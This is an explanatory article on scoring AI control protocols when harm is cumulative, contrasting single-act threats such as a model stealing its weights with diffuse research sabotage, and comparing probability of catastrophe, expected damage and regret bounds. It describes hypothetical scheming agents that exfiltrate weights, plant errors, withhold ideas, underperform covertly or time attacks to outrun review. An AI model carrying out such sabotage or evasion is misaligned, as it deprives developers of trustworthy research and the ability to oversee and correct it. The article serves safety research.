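# Safety metrics for AI control when harm is cumulative

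## Harm from one act and harm from many

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how much harm an AI system could do if it were trying to, given the safeguards around it, and how to keep that harm acceptably low. Alignment is the older and larger effort to build systems that do not try to cause harm. Control researchers study what happens if alignment has failed without anyone noticing.

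Anthropic traces the field of AI control to a 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research. Redwood's stated goal, in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, is for AI companies to make sure that their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if their AIs have aims their developers did not intend (misalignment) and deliberately work against those measures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) similarly treats training as the first line of defence and control as the second, which limits the damage if training fails.

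Here, an AI system "tries" or "intends" to cause harm if it picks its outputs for their harmful effect, whether or not it has an inner life. A control protocol is the set of safeguards under which a company uses a system. Control researchers score protocols rather than systems because the same system can be safe enough under one protocol and far too dangerous under another.

### Why the tests assume bad intent

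Researchers score a protocol with a control evaluation. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this as a game between two teams. The blue team runs the safeguards. The red team controls how the AI system behaves, which it can do by instructing or retraining the model, and tries to cause a harmless stand-in for a real harm. Researchers judge the protocol by how far the red team gets.

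A team of people decides how the system behaves in the test because letting it work normally and counting the harm would be close to useless at the moment, at least for research. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. A careless protocol and an excellent one would therefore both score near zero, and neither score would apply to a later model that behaved differently. Nor can anyone replace the test by checking the system's intentions. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no reliable methods for assessing how misaligned a model is, and a misaligned model would have reason to behave well whenever it might be under examination.

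Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, speaking to 80,000 Hours, guessed that fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so a second employee who reviews a sensitive request is probably not a spy. But with copies of one AI model, probably either all of them are scheming or none are. A company using the model needs to know how it would fare if all the copies were scheming, and an average over the two possibilities does not show that.

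The resulting score is conditional on the system trying to cause harm, so a 2% chance of some catastrophe means a 2% chance if the system tries to cause it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it would try can multiply the two and get 0.2%, but the 10% is a guess, and the evaluation doesn't depend on it.

Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* gives the main defence of assuming that a system always tries to subvert safeguards, knows how they work and picks the best available strategy. Safeguards that hold against such a system will also hold against a weaker or less determined one. It is also easier to test whether a model can carry out a given strategy than to find out what strategy it would have come up with. But the post expresses doubt that most of the risk lies in situations where all of these assumptions are true, and suggests that only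 about half of control research should make them. UK AISI argues that near-term models are unlikely to respond to safeguards in the best possible way, so a company could design cheaper protocols around what those models cannot do.

A control score can also understate the risk, because a red team can miss a strategy. Shah and colleagues point out that stress tests are better at establishing weaknesses than at establishing guarantees. The score therefore combines a pessimistic assumption about the system's aims with a possibly optimistic one about the testers' inventiveness.

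### Concentrated and diffuse threats

Suppose a company gives 10,000 research tasks a year to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Much of the work is safety research, and later projects build on the results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI research agent whose tasks would each take a person 5 to 15 days. If the company's tasks are that size, a year of its agents' work would take people 50,000 to 150,000 days, or about 230 to 680 researchers working 220 days each. A staff of ordinary size could not read all of it closely.

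Agents at this company could cause serious harm through one act or through many. A single agent could copy the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, to an outside computer. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the company has no dependable way to take a copy back, so one success may be enough. Alternatively, the agents could place small errors in 300 of the year's safety studies. Each error would do little harm, but together they might lead the company to trust a safety method that does not work or to drop one that does.

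The theft is a concentrated threat, in which one act, or very few, can cause a catastrophe. The 300 errors are a diffuse threat, in which serious harm requires many acts, each minor and only weak evidence of bad intent. Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research set out these terms in April 2025 in *How can we solve diffuse threats like research sabotage with AI control?*. Anthropic has since adopted them. Its example of a concentrated threat is a model stealing its own weights, and its examples of diffuse threats include research sabotage.

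In research sabotage, an AI system deliberately spoils the research it is carrying out. Buhl and colleagues' examples are faked data, misleading experimental set-ups, and false claims or faulty code in the finished paper. Hebbar's earlier talk, *Low-stakes Control* (2025), also included withholding good ideas, which need not leave any error in the record. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) uses a wider category, work sabotage, for any case in which an AI system thwarts efforts to use it for progress on alignment, safety or security. The roadmap treats this threat as theoretical, but it is worth preparing for because leading developers plan to automate AI research and to use AI systems to align their more powerful successors. Spoiled safety research could therefore affect systems that do not exist yet.

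The definition depends on the word "deliberate", which is hard to apply to diffuse threats. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which it does not know it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line by mistake because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Copied weights on an outside computer are hard to explain as a mistake, but a wrong number in one of 10,000 studies is not, since honest agents get numbers wrong too. If honest agents would have left flaws in 500 of the year's results anyway, finding one more flawed result is almost no evidence of sabotage.

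In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a closely related idea, the low-stakes setting, in which no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behavior matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He also gave a formal version, as a bound on total loss. The definition requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources, since a few decisions would then matter a great deal. The company above is therefore not in a low-stakes setting as long as an agent could get at the weights, even if the company's research, taken alone, would qualify.

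Hebbar's talk in March 2025 still called the two kinds of threat "low-stakes" and "high-stakes". "Diffuse" and "concentrated" seem better, because "low-stakes" suggests that little is at stake. Christiano had warned against that reading. He described a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to be made in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous harm in that world if people could not understand what it was doing, but the harm would build up gradually, without any sudden seizure of power. In a low-stakes setting, the stakes of each decision are low, but the definition puts no limit on the total harm from a long run of bad decisions.

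### How many acts it takes

The single theft and the hundreds of errors are two points on a continuous range. For example, one sabotage campaign against the company's 10,000 tasks might need a single successful act, another 20 and a third 2,000.

In the campaign that needs 2,000 acts, the agent has to spoil a fifth of the year's work. At an even pace, it will have carried out only 500 of those acts by the end of March, so a company that notices by then that its research has become worse can still prevent most of the harm. Average behaviour is a sensible metric for this campaign. It is nearly worthless for the campaign that needs one act, because an agent that behaves perfectly in 9,999 tasks and steals the weights in the last one still has a nearly perfect average.

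The campaign of 20 acts is the difficult case because it affects only 0.2% of the tasks, too few to change an average much, yet no single act is a catastrophe. If the acts are evenly spaced, one occurs every 18 days and the company has most of a year to respond. But at 10,000 tasks a year, or about 27 a day, all 20 acts could also fall on the same day, and the campaign would be over before anyone had reviewed the first. For a company that needs a week to respond, the slow campaign is close to a diffuse threat and the fast one is close to a concentrated threat.

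Hebbar writes in *Low-stakes Control* that nobody really knows where research sabotage falls in this range, and he describes two scenarios that both seem possible to him. In the first, researchers ask an AI for experiment ideas 10,000 times and get a deliberately poor answer each time. In the second, there are only 100 experiments to spoil, they share code, and 10 bugs in the shared parts are enough for the whole alignment project to go badly. The AI has the same aim in both scenarios, but the second takes a thousandth as many acts.

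The stories differ largely in how the research is organised, so the number of acts a campaign needs depends on more than the AI system. That number can also change. Buhl and colleagues, who call the smallest sufficient number Z, warn that a system that becomes more capable during deployment may gain access to acts that each do more harm, and so need fewer of them. They also note that errors could accumulate from one run of an agent to the next unless the runs are isolated. A company that has good reason to think it faces a threat requiring 2,000 acts this year may face one requiring 20 next year.

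The number of successful acts a campaign needs can differ from the number it attempts, and safety depends on both. Suppose that a protocol stops 99% of harmful acts, each independently of the others. A single attempt at theft then has a 1% chance of success. If the agents instead attempt 2,000 small acts of sabotage, about 20 get through. A campaign that needs 20 successes has roughly an even chance of reaching its goal, while one that needs all 2,000 has almost no chance. The protocol stops 99% of attacks in all three cases, so the company cannot judge whether it is safe without also knowing how many successes the harm requires.

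### Metric, estimate and budget

A reported sabotage figure of 80 tasks a year could be a claim about what would happen, a test result, or a limit approved by the company's board. These are easy to confuse because they have the same units.

A metric is the quantity the company measures. The company might choose the number of tasks a year in which a deliberate error would survive into a result that other people use, if the agents were sabotaging. This number has a true value under the company's present protocol, but nobody knows it. Choosing this metric means giving a trivial error in a footnote the same weight as an error that ends a promising line of research.

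An estimate is what the evidence indicates about the metric's value. In an invented example, a red team attempts sabotage in 500 test tasks and succeeds in 4. If the test tasks resemble the real ones, the estimated success rate is 0.8%, or 80 tasks out of 10,000. With so few successes, a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 20 tasks to about 200. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for the chance that the red team overlooked a better strategy or that the test tasks were unlike the real ones.

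A damage budget is the amount of accumulated harm the company will accept over a stated scope and period. It could be 100 such tasks a year across all safety research. Experiments can't determine this number, because it depends on what the research is worth and on who bears the loss if it goes wrong. Shah and colleagues take a similar view of severe harm in general. They leave the exact threshold open and write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe.

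Running 5,000 test tasks instead of 500 would narrow the interval without changing the true value. Better safeguards would lower the true value, but the company would have to test again to learn by how much. Raising the budget from 100 to 300 would put the whole interval under it without making anyone safer.

The distinction between metric and estimate is the easier one to overlook. Redwood Research's post on conservative assumptions describes an experiment that measured how often deliberately flawed code got past every safeguard. The researchers used that rate both as a conservative estimate of risk and as the metric for improving the safeguards. This is reasonable, but a company that keeps adjusting its protocol until the rate falls should expect part of the drop to be specific to the test, and will want new tasks for the final estimate.

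With an estimate of 80, an interval from 20 to 200 and a budget of 100, the company is within its budget if the budget applies to the best guess, but not if it applies to the top of the interval. The company would do well to decide which applies before it sees the result.

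## Probability of catastrophe, the measure for single-act threats

The probability of catastrophe is the chance that at least one catastrophic act succeeds during a deployment if the system attempts one. For a system that tries to steal a model's weights, this is the chance that a copy gets out at least once.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for approving AI deployments on a version of this probability. A safety case, as the paper uses the term, is an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper splits that probability into the chance that any system makes a competent attempt and the chance that, if there are attempts, one succeeds before the developer catches any. A control evaluation estimates only the second part, because it assumes that attempts occur.

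### From one act to ten thousand

Suppose that each act has a chance h of causing a catastrophe, independently of all the others. One act then passes without a catastrophe with probability 1 − h, and T acts all pass with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h, the probability of catastrophe per task, is 0.01%, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 1% over 100 tasks, 63% over 10,000 and 86% over 20,000. A risk that looks negligible in each task therefore makes catastrophe more likely than not over a year of 10,000 tasks.

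Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the same formula for the probability that an AI agent takes at least one harmful action in T steps. They write that doubling T raises this probability "super-linearly at small h", which would mean that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability. The formula is right, but this description of it is wrong, because doubling T multiplies the probability by 1 + (1 − h)^T, which is less than 2 when h is above zero. With h at 0.01%, going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the probability by 1.99, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 multiplies it by 1.37. The curve is concave because the later steps can add to the probability only in runs where all the earlier steps were harmless.

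Risk could grow faster than the number of acts if h rose from one act to the next. This might happen if a system learned about the safeguards from failed attempts that nobody noticed, a possibility that Clymer and colleagues raise. The formula would then need a different value of h for each act.

The value of h is hard to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee call its base rates thin and non-stationary, since harmful actions are rare and an adversary works to make past estimates useless. They describe all their own numbers as illustrative. Even if a red team fails in all 500 of its attempts, the 95% upper limit on h is still about 0.6%, sixty times the value in the example.

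Independence is a strong assumption too, particularly when all the agents are copies of one model facing the same safeguards. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the safeguards have a hole through which each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and otherwise no attempt can succeed. The average chance of success per attempt is 0.01%, as before. But over 10,000 attempts the probability of catastrophe is about 1% instead of 63%, because at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed if the hole exists. A company that knows only the average success rate can't tell these cases apart.

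When risk accrues with time rather than with countable acts, the same reasoning applies to a monthly hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a month given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sums the hazards to a total H, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes H equal to 0.12 and the probability about 11%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting each frontier company to a set amount of existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors, and gives 1% as an example. At exactly 1% a month, one company's probability of catastrophe would reach about 45% after five years. Five companies would together reach the same probability in one year if their hazards were independent. The proposal concerns the actual risk, whereas a control score assumes that the system is trying to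 cause a catastrophe.

### When a failed attempt changes the odds

Clymer and colleagues call 1 − (1 − p)^n a "naive" model of the chance that at least one of n systems causes an unacceptable outcome, where p is each system's chance of doing so. Their main objection is that it ignores how developers react. A developer that catches a system competently trying to copy out its weights will respond, and might withdraw all its systems until it has a new safety case.

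Under that strict policy, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before any attempt is caught. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and c the chance that the developer catches it. Other attempts change nothing, so the first attempt to succeed or be caught determines the outcome, and the probability of catastrophe is s / (s + c). If s is 0.01% and c is 1%, the probability is about 1%, however many attempts the systems make. Raising c to 10% lowers it to about 0.1%. The naive formula gives 63% for the same s and 10,000 attempts, so what the developer does after a failed attempt can affect the risk more than anything in the attempt itself.

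The lower figure holds only if attempts come one at a time. If many systems act at once, the developer has no chance to react between attempts, and the original formula is more accurate. To account for systems that learn from unnoticed failures, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving a system a conservative number of failed practice attempts before measuring its chance of success.

This reasoning does not apply well to diffuse threats, where a caught act looks like an honest mistake. The company with 10,000 research tasks a year has 500 honest mistakes among them. If it shut down its agents at the first flawed result it found, it would probably stop the work within days or weeks, even without any sabotage.

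### Four premises

The probability of catastrophe is a good score when the outcome is binary, one success is enough, the severity is roughly fixed and a second success adds little. Weight theft fits these conditions fairly well, since a usable copy is either outside the company or not, and a second copy changes little. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the first success matters so much because a bank can hold money in reserve against a financial loss, but no reserve can recover leaked data.

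Research sabotage does not have a binary outcome in this sense. If agents spoil 300 safety studies in a year, the company is worse off than if they had spoiled 100, and better off than if they had spoiled 1,000. The damage may become unacceptable at some point, but the company is harmed well before then.

The premise that one success is enough does not hold for diffuse threats, by definition. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues relies on this. They argue that an AI research agent can be safe enough if it answers correctly most of the time, because effective research sabotage would take more bad acts than its remaining error rate allows. The argument doesn't work for an agent with access to the weights, because a single bad act could be catastrophic.

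Even for sudden disasters, a probability of catastrophe does not show how severe the catastrophe would be. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities. A 1% chance of one is not comparable to a 1% chance of the other. Clymer and colleagues therefore set lower acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes, following the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose risk matrix has five levels of severity and five of likelihood. This works when each event can be assigned a severity level on its own. But sabotaged studies could each be rated at the mildest level, and the matrix would have no entry for the combined harm of 300 of them.

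Of these premises, diffuse threats most plainly violate the last, that a second success adds little harm. A second spoiled study might do as much harm as the first, or more if it appears to confirm the first one's findings. The damage curve, which relates accumulated sabotage to final harm, could take several shapes, but there is no reason to expect it to flatten after a single act.

### Zero or one

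Someone who applies the metric to research sabotage anyway has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. The two obvious choices both give useless scores.

One way to apply this measure to cumulative harm is to keep the ordinary meaning of catastrophe and ask whether any single act is catastrophic. Shah and colleagues define severe harm in terms of incidents and exclude harm that happens regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, since fatal crashes are already common. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would also exclude an AI that sabotages research every day, because the sabotage is regular and each spoiled study is minor on its own. A company that checked each act against such a definition would find no catastrophe after 300 or even 3,000 spoiled studies.

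The second choice is to count any successful act of sabotage as a failure. Suppose the agents attempt 2,000 acts and the company is choosing between three protocols:

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successful acts | Probability that a single act is catastrophic | Probability that at least one act succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 | over 99.9999% |
| 90% | 200 | 0 | over 99.9999% |
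| 99% | 20 | 0 | over 99.9999% |

The third protocol lets through a fiftieth as many attacks as the first, but neither probability shows this difference. The last column technically ranks the protocols, since the best has about two chances in a billion of stopping every attack, but no experiment could detect a difference that small. To compare the protocols, the company would have to use the success rate per attempt instead of the probability of catastrophe.

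Setting a threshold for this probability makes the problem worse. If the company required at most a 0.1% chance that any of the 2,000 acts succeeds, it would need to stop all but about one attempt in two million. It might abandon useful research to meet this standard, even though the harm prevented could be as small as one bad footnote.

A more promising repair is to define catastrophe as at least Z successes. If Z is 20, the protocol that stops 99% of attempts has about a 53% chance of catastrophe, and the one that stops 99.5% has about a 0.3% chance. The measure separates them only because both let through close to 20 attempts. If Z is 200, both have practically no chance of catastrophe, and if Z is 2, both are almost certain to fail. In Hebbar's two stories about research sabotage, Z is 10 and 10,000. Buhl and colleagues suggest using probability distributions for the error rate and Z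 instead of fixed values. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the final probability would then depend more on beliefs about Z than on how well the protocol performed.

### Sabotage as a cause of later catastrophe

A good argument for keeping the metric anyway is that spoiled safety research is bad mainly because it makes a later catastrophe more likely. If so, the probability of catastrophe is still what matters in the end, and the mistake was to look for the catastrophe during the deployment.

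Google DeepMind seems to have had something like this in mind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the company's argument that its models cannot yet scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own aims. The reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm in the argument, but they note that it discusses how sabotage of code, research or decisions could indirectly lead to severe harm in the future.

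Gan's model is about the pace of AI development, not sabotage, but it can illustrate the argument with numbers. In the model, safety research accumulates knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later AI model. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard in 2.9 months. If undetected sabotage made those months of research worthless, the later hazard would be twice what the lab believed. A lab expecting a total hazard of 0.10, or a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, would face 0.20, or 18%.

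This way of counting ranks errors sensibly. An error that nobody ever relies on scores close to zero, while one that ends a good line of research scores highly. It also puts sabotage and theft on the same scale. It seems largely right as an account of why research sabotage matters.

An evaluation can't observe the probability that a successful attack later leads to catastrophe. When a red team tests for weight theft, it can see whether a harmless stand-in for the weights reaches an outside computer, which is very close to the harm itself. But a test of research sabotage ends with a flawed study. For that study to lead to catastrophe, people have to believe it, the company has to rely on the result, a later model has to be dangerous, and the safety method has to fail when it is needed. These steps could take years and involve models that nobody has built.

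Shah and colleagues argue that developers have to decide how to prevent severe harms before observing any, so waiting to see what happens won't work either. Even after a disaster, it might be impossible to say how much of it was due to a few bad studies written by an earlier model.

There is also no reliable way to calculate the missing steps. Gan writes that nobody has measured, in units of hazard, how productive safety research is, and takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the probabilities of the four steps above could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81.

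But much of this uncertainty doesn't matter when a company compares two protocols for the same research. The later steps are the same for both, so if one protocol lets through a fifth as much damage of the same kind, it is safer whatever those probabilities are. The company can therefore learn a lot by measuring the damage when the agents hand over the research, if it can add up errors of different sizes.

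## Expected total damage

Expected total damage is the average, over chance, of the summed harm of all the acts in a deployment. If H₁ is the harm from the first act, H₂ the harm from the second and so on for T acts, the metric is

E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T]

where E[ ] means the average over everything that chance could decide, such as which errors a reviewer happens to notice. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for regulating AI, defines AI risk in much the same way, as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified period. The period has to be part of the definition because two years of sabotage will usually do more harm than one.

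The three protocols described earlier stop 50%, 90% and 99% of the agents' 2,000 attempts in a year. If each successful attempt does five researcher-days of damage on average, the expected total damage under the three protocols is 5,000, 1,000 and 100 researcher-days. Unlike the probability of at least one success, this metric clearly separates the protocols.

### Adding up harms that are not independent

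The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T] = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + … + E[H_T]

Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and points out that the expected losses from separate acts add up to the expected total even if the acts are not independent, as long as the expectations are finite and no loss is counted twice. For example, suppose two acts each have a 50% chance of causing a loss of ten researcher-days. If they are independent, the total loss is 0, 10 or 20 days, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is either 0 or 20 days, with equal probability. The expected total is 10 days in both cases.

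This makes the metric easy to compute. A company can estimate the average harm per task from a sample and multiply by the number of tasks, without knowing whether the agents' successes tend to cluster. For the same reason, the metric doesn't distinguish clustered successes from independent ones. Suppose protocol A has an independent 1% chance of letting each of the 2,000 acts through. Protocol B has a 1% chance in any given year of containing a flaw that lets all 2,000 through, and otherwise it stops every one. Both let through 20 acts on average, so both have an expected damage of 100 researcher-days. Under A, the damage falls between about 55 and 145 days in roughly 19 years out of 20. Under B, it is zero in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 days in the other.

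Clustering can still change the mean if it changes how much harm each act does. If 2,000 false results support one another so well that nobody doubts any of them, each might do more than five days' damage, and B's expected damage would then be higher. A red team therefore has to measure an act's harm as part of a campaign and allow for the company's reactions, since the hundredth act may face stricter safeguards than the first.

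Multiplying averages can also give the wrong expected damage when the factors are dependent. Nagaraj and Lee simulate an AI agent in a bank, using invented numbers. The harm depends on the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far it reaches. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure in the simulation is $1,775, because an attack raises all three factors at once.

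Srivastava avoids this mistake by conditioning each factor on the ones before it: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the failures that do. For the company, severity is therefore the average cost of the errors that got past the safeguards. If large errors are easier to notice, the average attempted error will cost more than the average successful one, so averaging over all attempts would overstate the damage.

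### Damage if the system is sabotaging

Like the probability of catastrophe, expected damage can be conditional on the system trying to cause harm, or weighted by the probability that it tries. If the chance of sabotage is 10%, a conditional figure of 100 researcher-days becomes a weighted figure of 10. Neither figure includes the company's losses from unintentional mistakes.

Control evaluations measure expected damage given that the system attempts harm, because the red team makes it do so. Shah and colleagues describe these evaluations as an extension of misuse tests, in which testers play malicious users.

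The other factor, the probability that a system tries, needs a different kind of test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) puts models in the role of a research assistant inside a frontier AI company, gives them research tasks and uses other models to grade the work for signs of sabotage. Some tasks concern safety and others concern ordinary improvements, such as better performance in mathematics, to show whether the purpose of the research affects the models' behaviour. A model that sabotaged none of these tasks could still cause 100 researcher-days of damage if it tried, so a good result does not lower the estimate of damage given an attempt.

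The weighted figure is closer to what a company would expect to lose, so a company could reasonably want it when choosing between safety projects. But the probability of an attempt can change. For deliberate misuse, Srivastava notes that it depends on the system and its controls, so a measured rate applies only to the version and level of effort tested. The same is probably true of a misaligned model that can detect which safeguards are in place.

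"Expected" also does not mean the average over everything a red team tries. Suppose that a red team tests three patterns of behaviour:

- small errors spread over 2,000 tasks, with an expected damage of 100 researcher-days
- larger errors in code that many projects share, with an expected damage of 240
- withholding good ideas, with an expected damage of 150

The control score is 240, the expected damage for the most damaging pattern tested. The average for the three patterns is 163, but adding ten patterns that do no damage would lower the average to 38 without making the protocol any safer. The expectation averages only over chance events, such as which errors reviewers catch, because the system would choose the pattern itself.

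Buhl and colleagues assume, even more pessimistically, that every error left after training has the worst possible outcome, because they cannot tell which errors the training feedback would miss.

### Regret and the low-stakes goal

Regret is the total value lost relative to the honest baseline, which is what an equally capable system would have produced without sabotage. If honest agents leave flaws in 500 of the year's 10,000 results and sabotaging agents leave flaws in 800, the regret comes from the extra 300, plus any useful ideas that the sabotaging agents withheld and honest agents would have mentioned. A count of damaged results would miss the withheld ideas.

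Christiano formally defines the low-stakes setting as a bound on regret, which is how far a system's total value falls short of what an aligned model would have achieved. The system makes T decisions, each of which can cause a loss of at most ρ, and retraining is delayed by k decisions. The goal is to keep regret within a constant multiple of ρk√T.

The bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so making four times as many decisions doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound on loss per decision. The bound is informative only if ρk, roughly the damage that can occur before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

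Christiano's argument starts by dividing the regret among the decisions. Let V_t be the expected value after the system's first t actual decisions, assuming that every later decision is honest, so V₀ is the expected value if every decision is honest. The loss from decision t is V_{t−1} − V_t, and the losses from all T decisions add up to V₀ − V_T, which is the regret. If a project's expected value falls from 1,000 to 998 after the first decision, stays there after the second and falls to 991 after the third and last, the regret is 2 + 0 + 7 = 9.

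This accounting handles acts that make one another worse, because it assigns the extra harm to the act that triggers it. For the same reason, ρ can be large even when each act is small. Suppose 20 spoiled studies would lead to a disaster but 19 would do little harm. The 20th is then assigned the full harm of the disaster, so ρ is as large as the disaster and the bound provides almost no guarantee.

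The second part of the argument is that a system that behaves badly under new conditions will cause some harm at first, but retraining will correct it before the harm becomes large. After each decision, the developer scores the result and adjusts the model slightly in the direction that would have done better, a method called gradient descent. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point), the total loss after T decisions provably exceeds that of the best fixed model by an amount that grows no faster than √T.

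Christiano's guarantee, of order k√T, worsens faster with the feedback delay k than it has to in the convex case. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives an optimal guarantee of order √(kT) for a constant delay. With a delay of ten decisions, √(kT) is about a third of k√T.

As Christiano acknowledges, the losses of neural networks are not convex, so gradient descent may settle on a model that is far from the best. He replies that this would hurt aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This is reasonable, but it assumes that an aligned model is about as easy to find as a misaligned one, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to establish.

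The need for a correct objective seems the more serious problem for research sabotage. The argument works only if the developer can score each decision by its true effect on value. Christiano concedes that nobody can, since the best decision may depend on facts that won't be known for years, so he aims only to do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know. But if an agent's faked result looks better to the graders than an honest one, retraining will reward the fakery, and more data and faster retraining would not help.

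### When some errors survive training

Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that training leaves behind. If the trained system still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound on regret becomes order

ρk√T + ρε′T

This claim appears in a footnote, without proof, as one that a version of the paper's safety argument could include. The new term grows in proportion to T, because retraining on the same feedback does not remove these errors.

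Suppose that ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.1%, and ignore the missing constants:

| Decisions, T | ρk√T | ρε′T | Sum per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | 0.0011 |

The two terms are equal when 10√T = 0.001T, which gives √T = 10,000 and T = 100 million. Beyond that point, the surviving errors cause most of the loss, and the loss per decision falls toward 0.001 but never below it. Faster retraining lowers only the first term. With the textbook's √(kT) in place of k√T, the two terms would be equal after 10 million decisions.

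How soon a company reaches 100 million decisions depends on what it counts as a decision. At 10,000 tasks a year, it would take 10,000 years if each task were one decision, but one year if each task involved 10,000 separate actions. Buhl and colleagues list what should count as an action as an open question. The choice also affects ρ, since a single action can usually do less harm than the whole task.

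The second term may be too pessimistic, because it counts the full ρ for every surviving error. If the average surviving error did a hundredth of that damage, the term would be a hundred times smaller. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges are less likely to miss severe errors, which would leave mostly minor ones. That might be true of honest mistakes, but a saboteur would look for severe errors that the judges miss, so the worst-case assumption makes sense for control.

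The two bounds are useful for showing which kind of loss will eventually matter most, but a company can't use either to calculate a number of researcher-days because the constants are unknown and could be large.

### Choosing a unit

Harms can be added only if they are measured in the same unit. Srivastava accepts expected losses only for harms with a true numerical scale, such as money, hours of outage or people affected. For harms that people can only rank as minor, serious or severe, he recommends estimating the probability of reaching a given level instead of turning the levels into numbers and averaging them. Nagaraj and Lee keep separate totals for financial loss, exposed data and broken rules because they see no fixed way to convert one into another.

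For research sabotage, the main candidates for a unit of damage are money, researcher-days and delay to a safety result. If a flawed study would take 10 researcher-days to redo and has already led colleagues to waste 60 researcher-days on follow-up work, the damage is 70 researcher-days, or $70,000 at $1,000 per day. If a safety method depended on the study, the flaw might also delay that method by three weeks.

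Measuring the damage from research sabotage in money makes it comparable with other business losses and includes computing costs, which researcher-days omit. But the value assigned to a study tends to be what it cost to produce, so a cheap experiment that would have revealed a dangerous flaw in a model counts for less than an expensive but unnecessary one.

Researcher-days are easier to estimate, because people can say how long a piece of work would take to repair. They also don't change when salaries do. However, a day lost by the only person who understands a problem counts the same as any other day. If the company never finds an error, there is no repair to count, so the estimate leaves out the harm from trusting a false result.

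Measuring damage by delay better reflects why the research is done, particularly if a safety method must be ready before a more capable model is. But delays don't necessarily add up. Two errors that each delay a different parallel project by three weeks may delay the final result by three weeks, not six. When losses overlap and only the largest counts, Srivastava shows that the expected combined loss is at least the largest of the separate expected losses and at most their sum. Measuring delay also assigns zero damage to a safety method that arrives on time but does not work.

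Researcher-days seem the best default unit for comparing protocols, as long as they include follow-up work wasted because of an error. A company that relies on the research to make safety decisions would need to report separately how many wrong conclusions it might act on.

### Rare, very large losses

The main objection to expected total damage is that an average can look acceptable even when it includes a small chance of an enormous loss. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research has to limit worst-case outcomes because the distribution of harm may be fat-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are much more common than in a bell curve. It points out that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and regular checks of the assumptions behind the safety argument, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

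This objection also applies to diffuse threats. No single act does much harm, and the results of many independent acts tend to average out, but copies of one model facing the same safeguards are not independent. Nagaraj and Lee simulate 256 agents with an expected loss of $59 each. With the same expected loss, the reserve needed to cover losses at the 99% level is $153 per agent if their failures are independent and $782, about five times as much, if they share a base model.

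Rare losses also make the mean hard to estimate. If most of the expected damage comes from something that happens once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing it. The estimate would then usually be too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, face the same objection in scoring ordinary agents. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Their safety score is

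1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where a violation is a breach of a set rule, such as issuing the wrong refund or changing a booking without permission. They also compute an overall reliability score, but it averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average. They treat any deterioration in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

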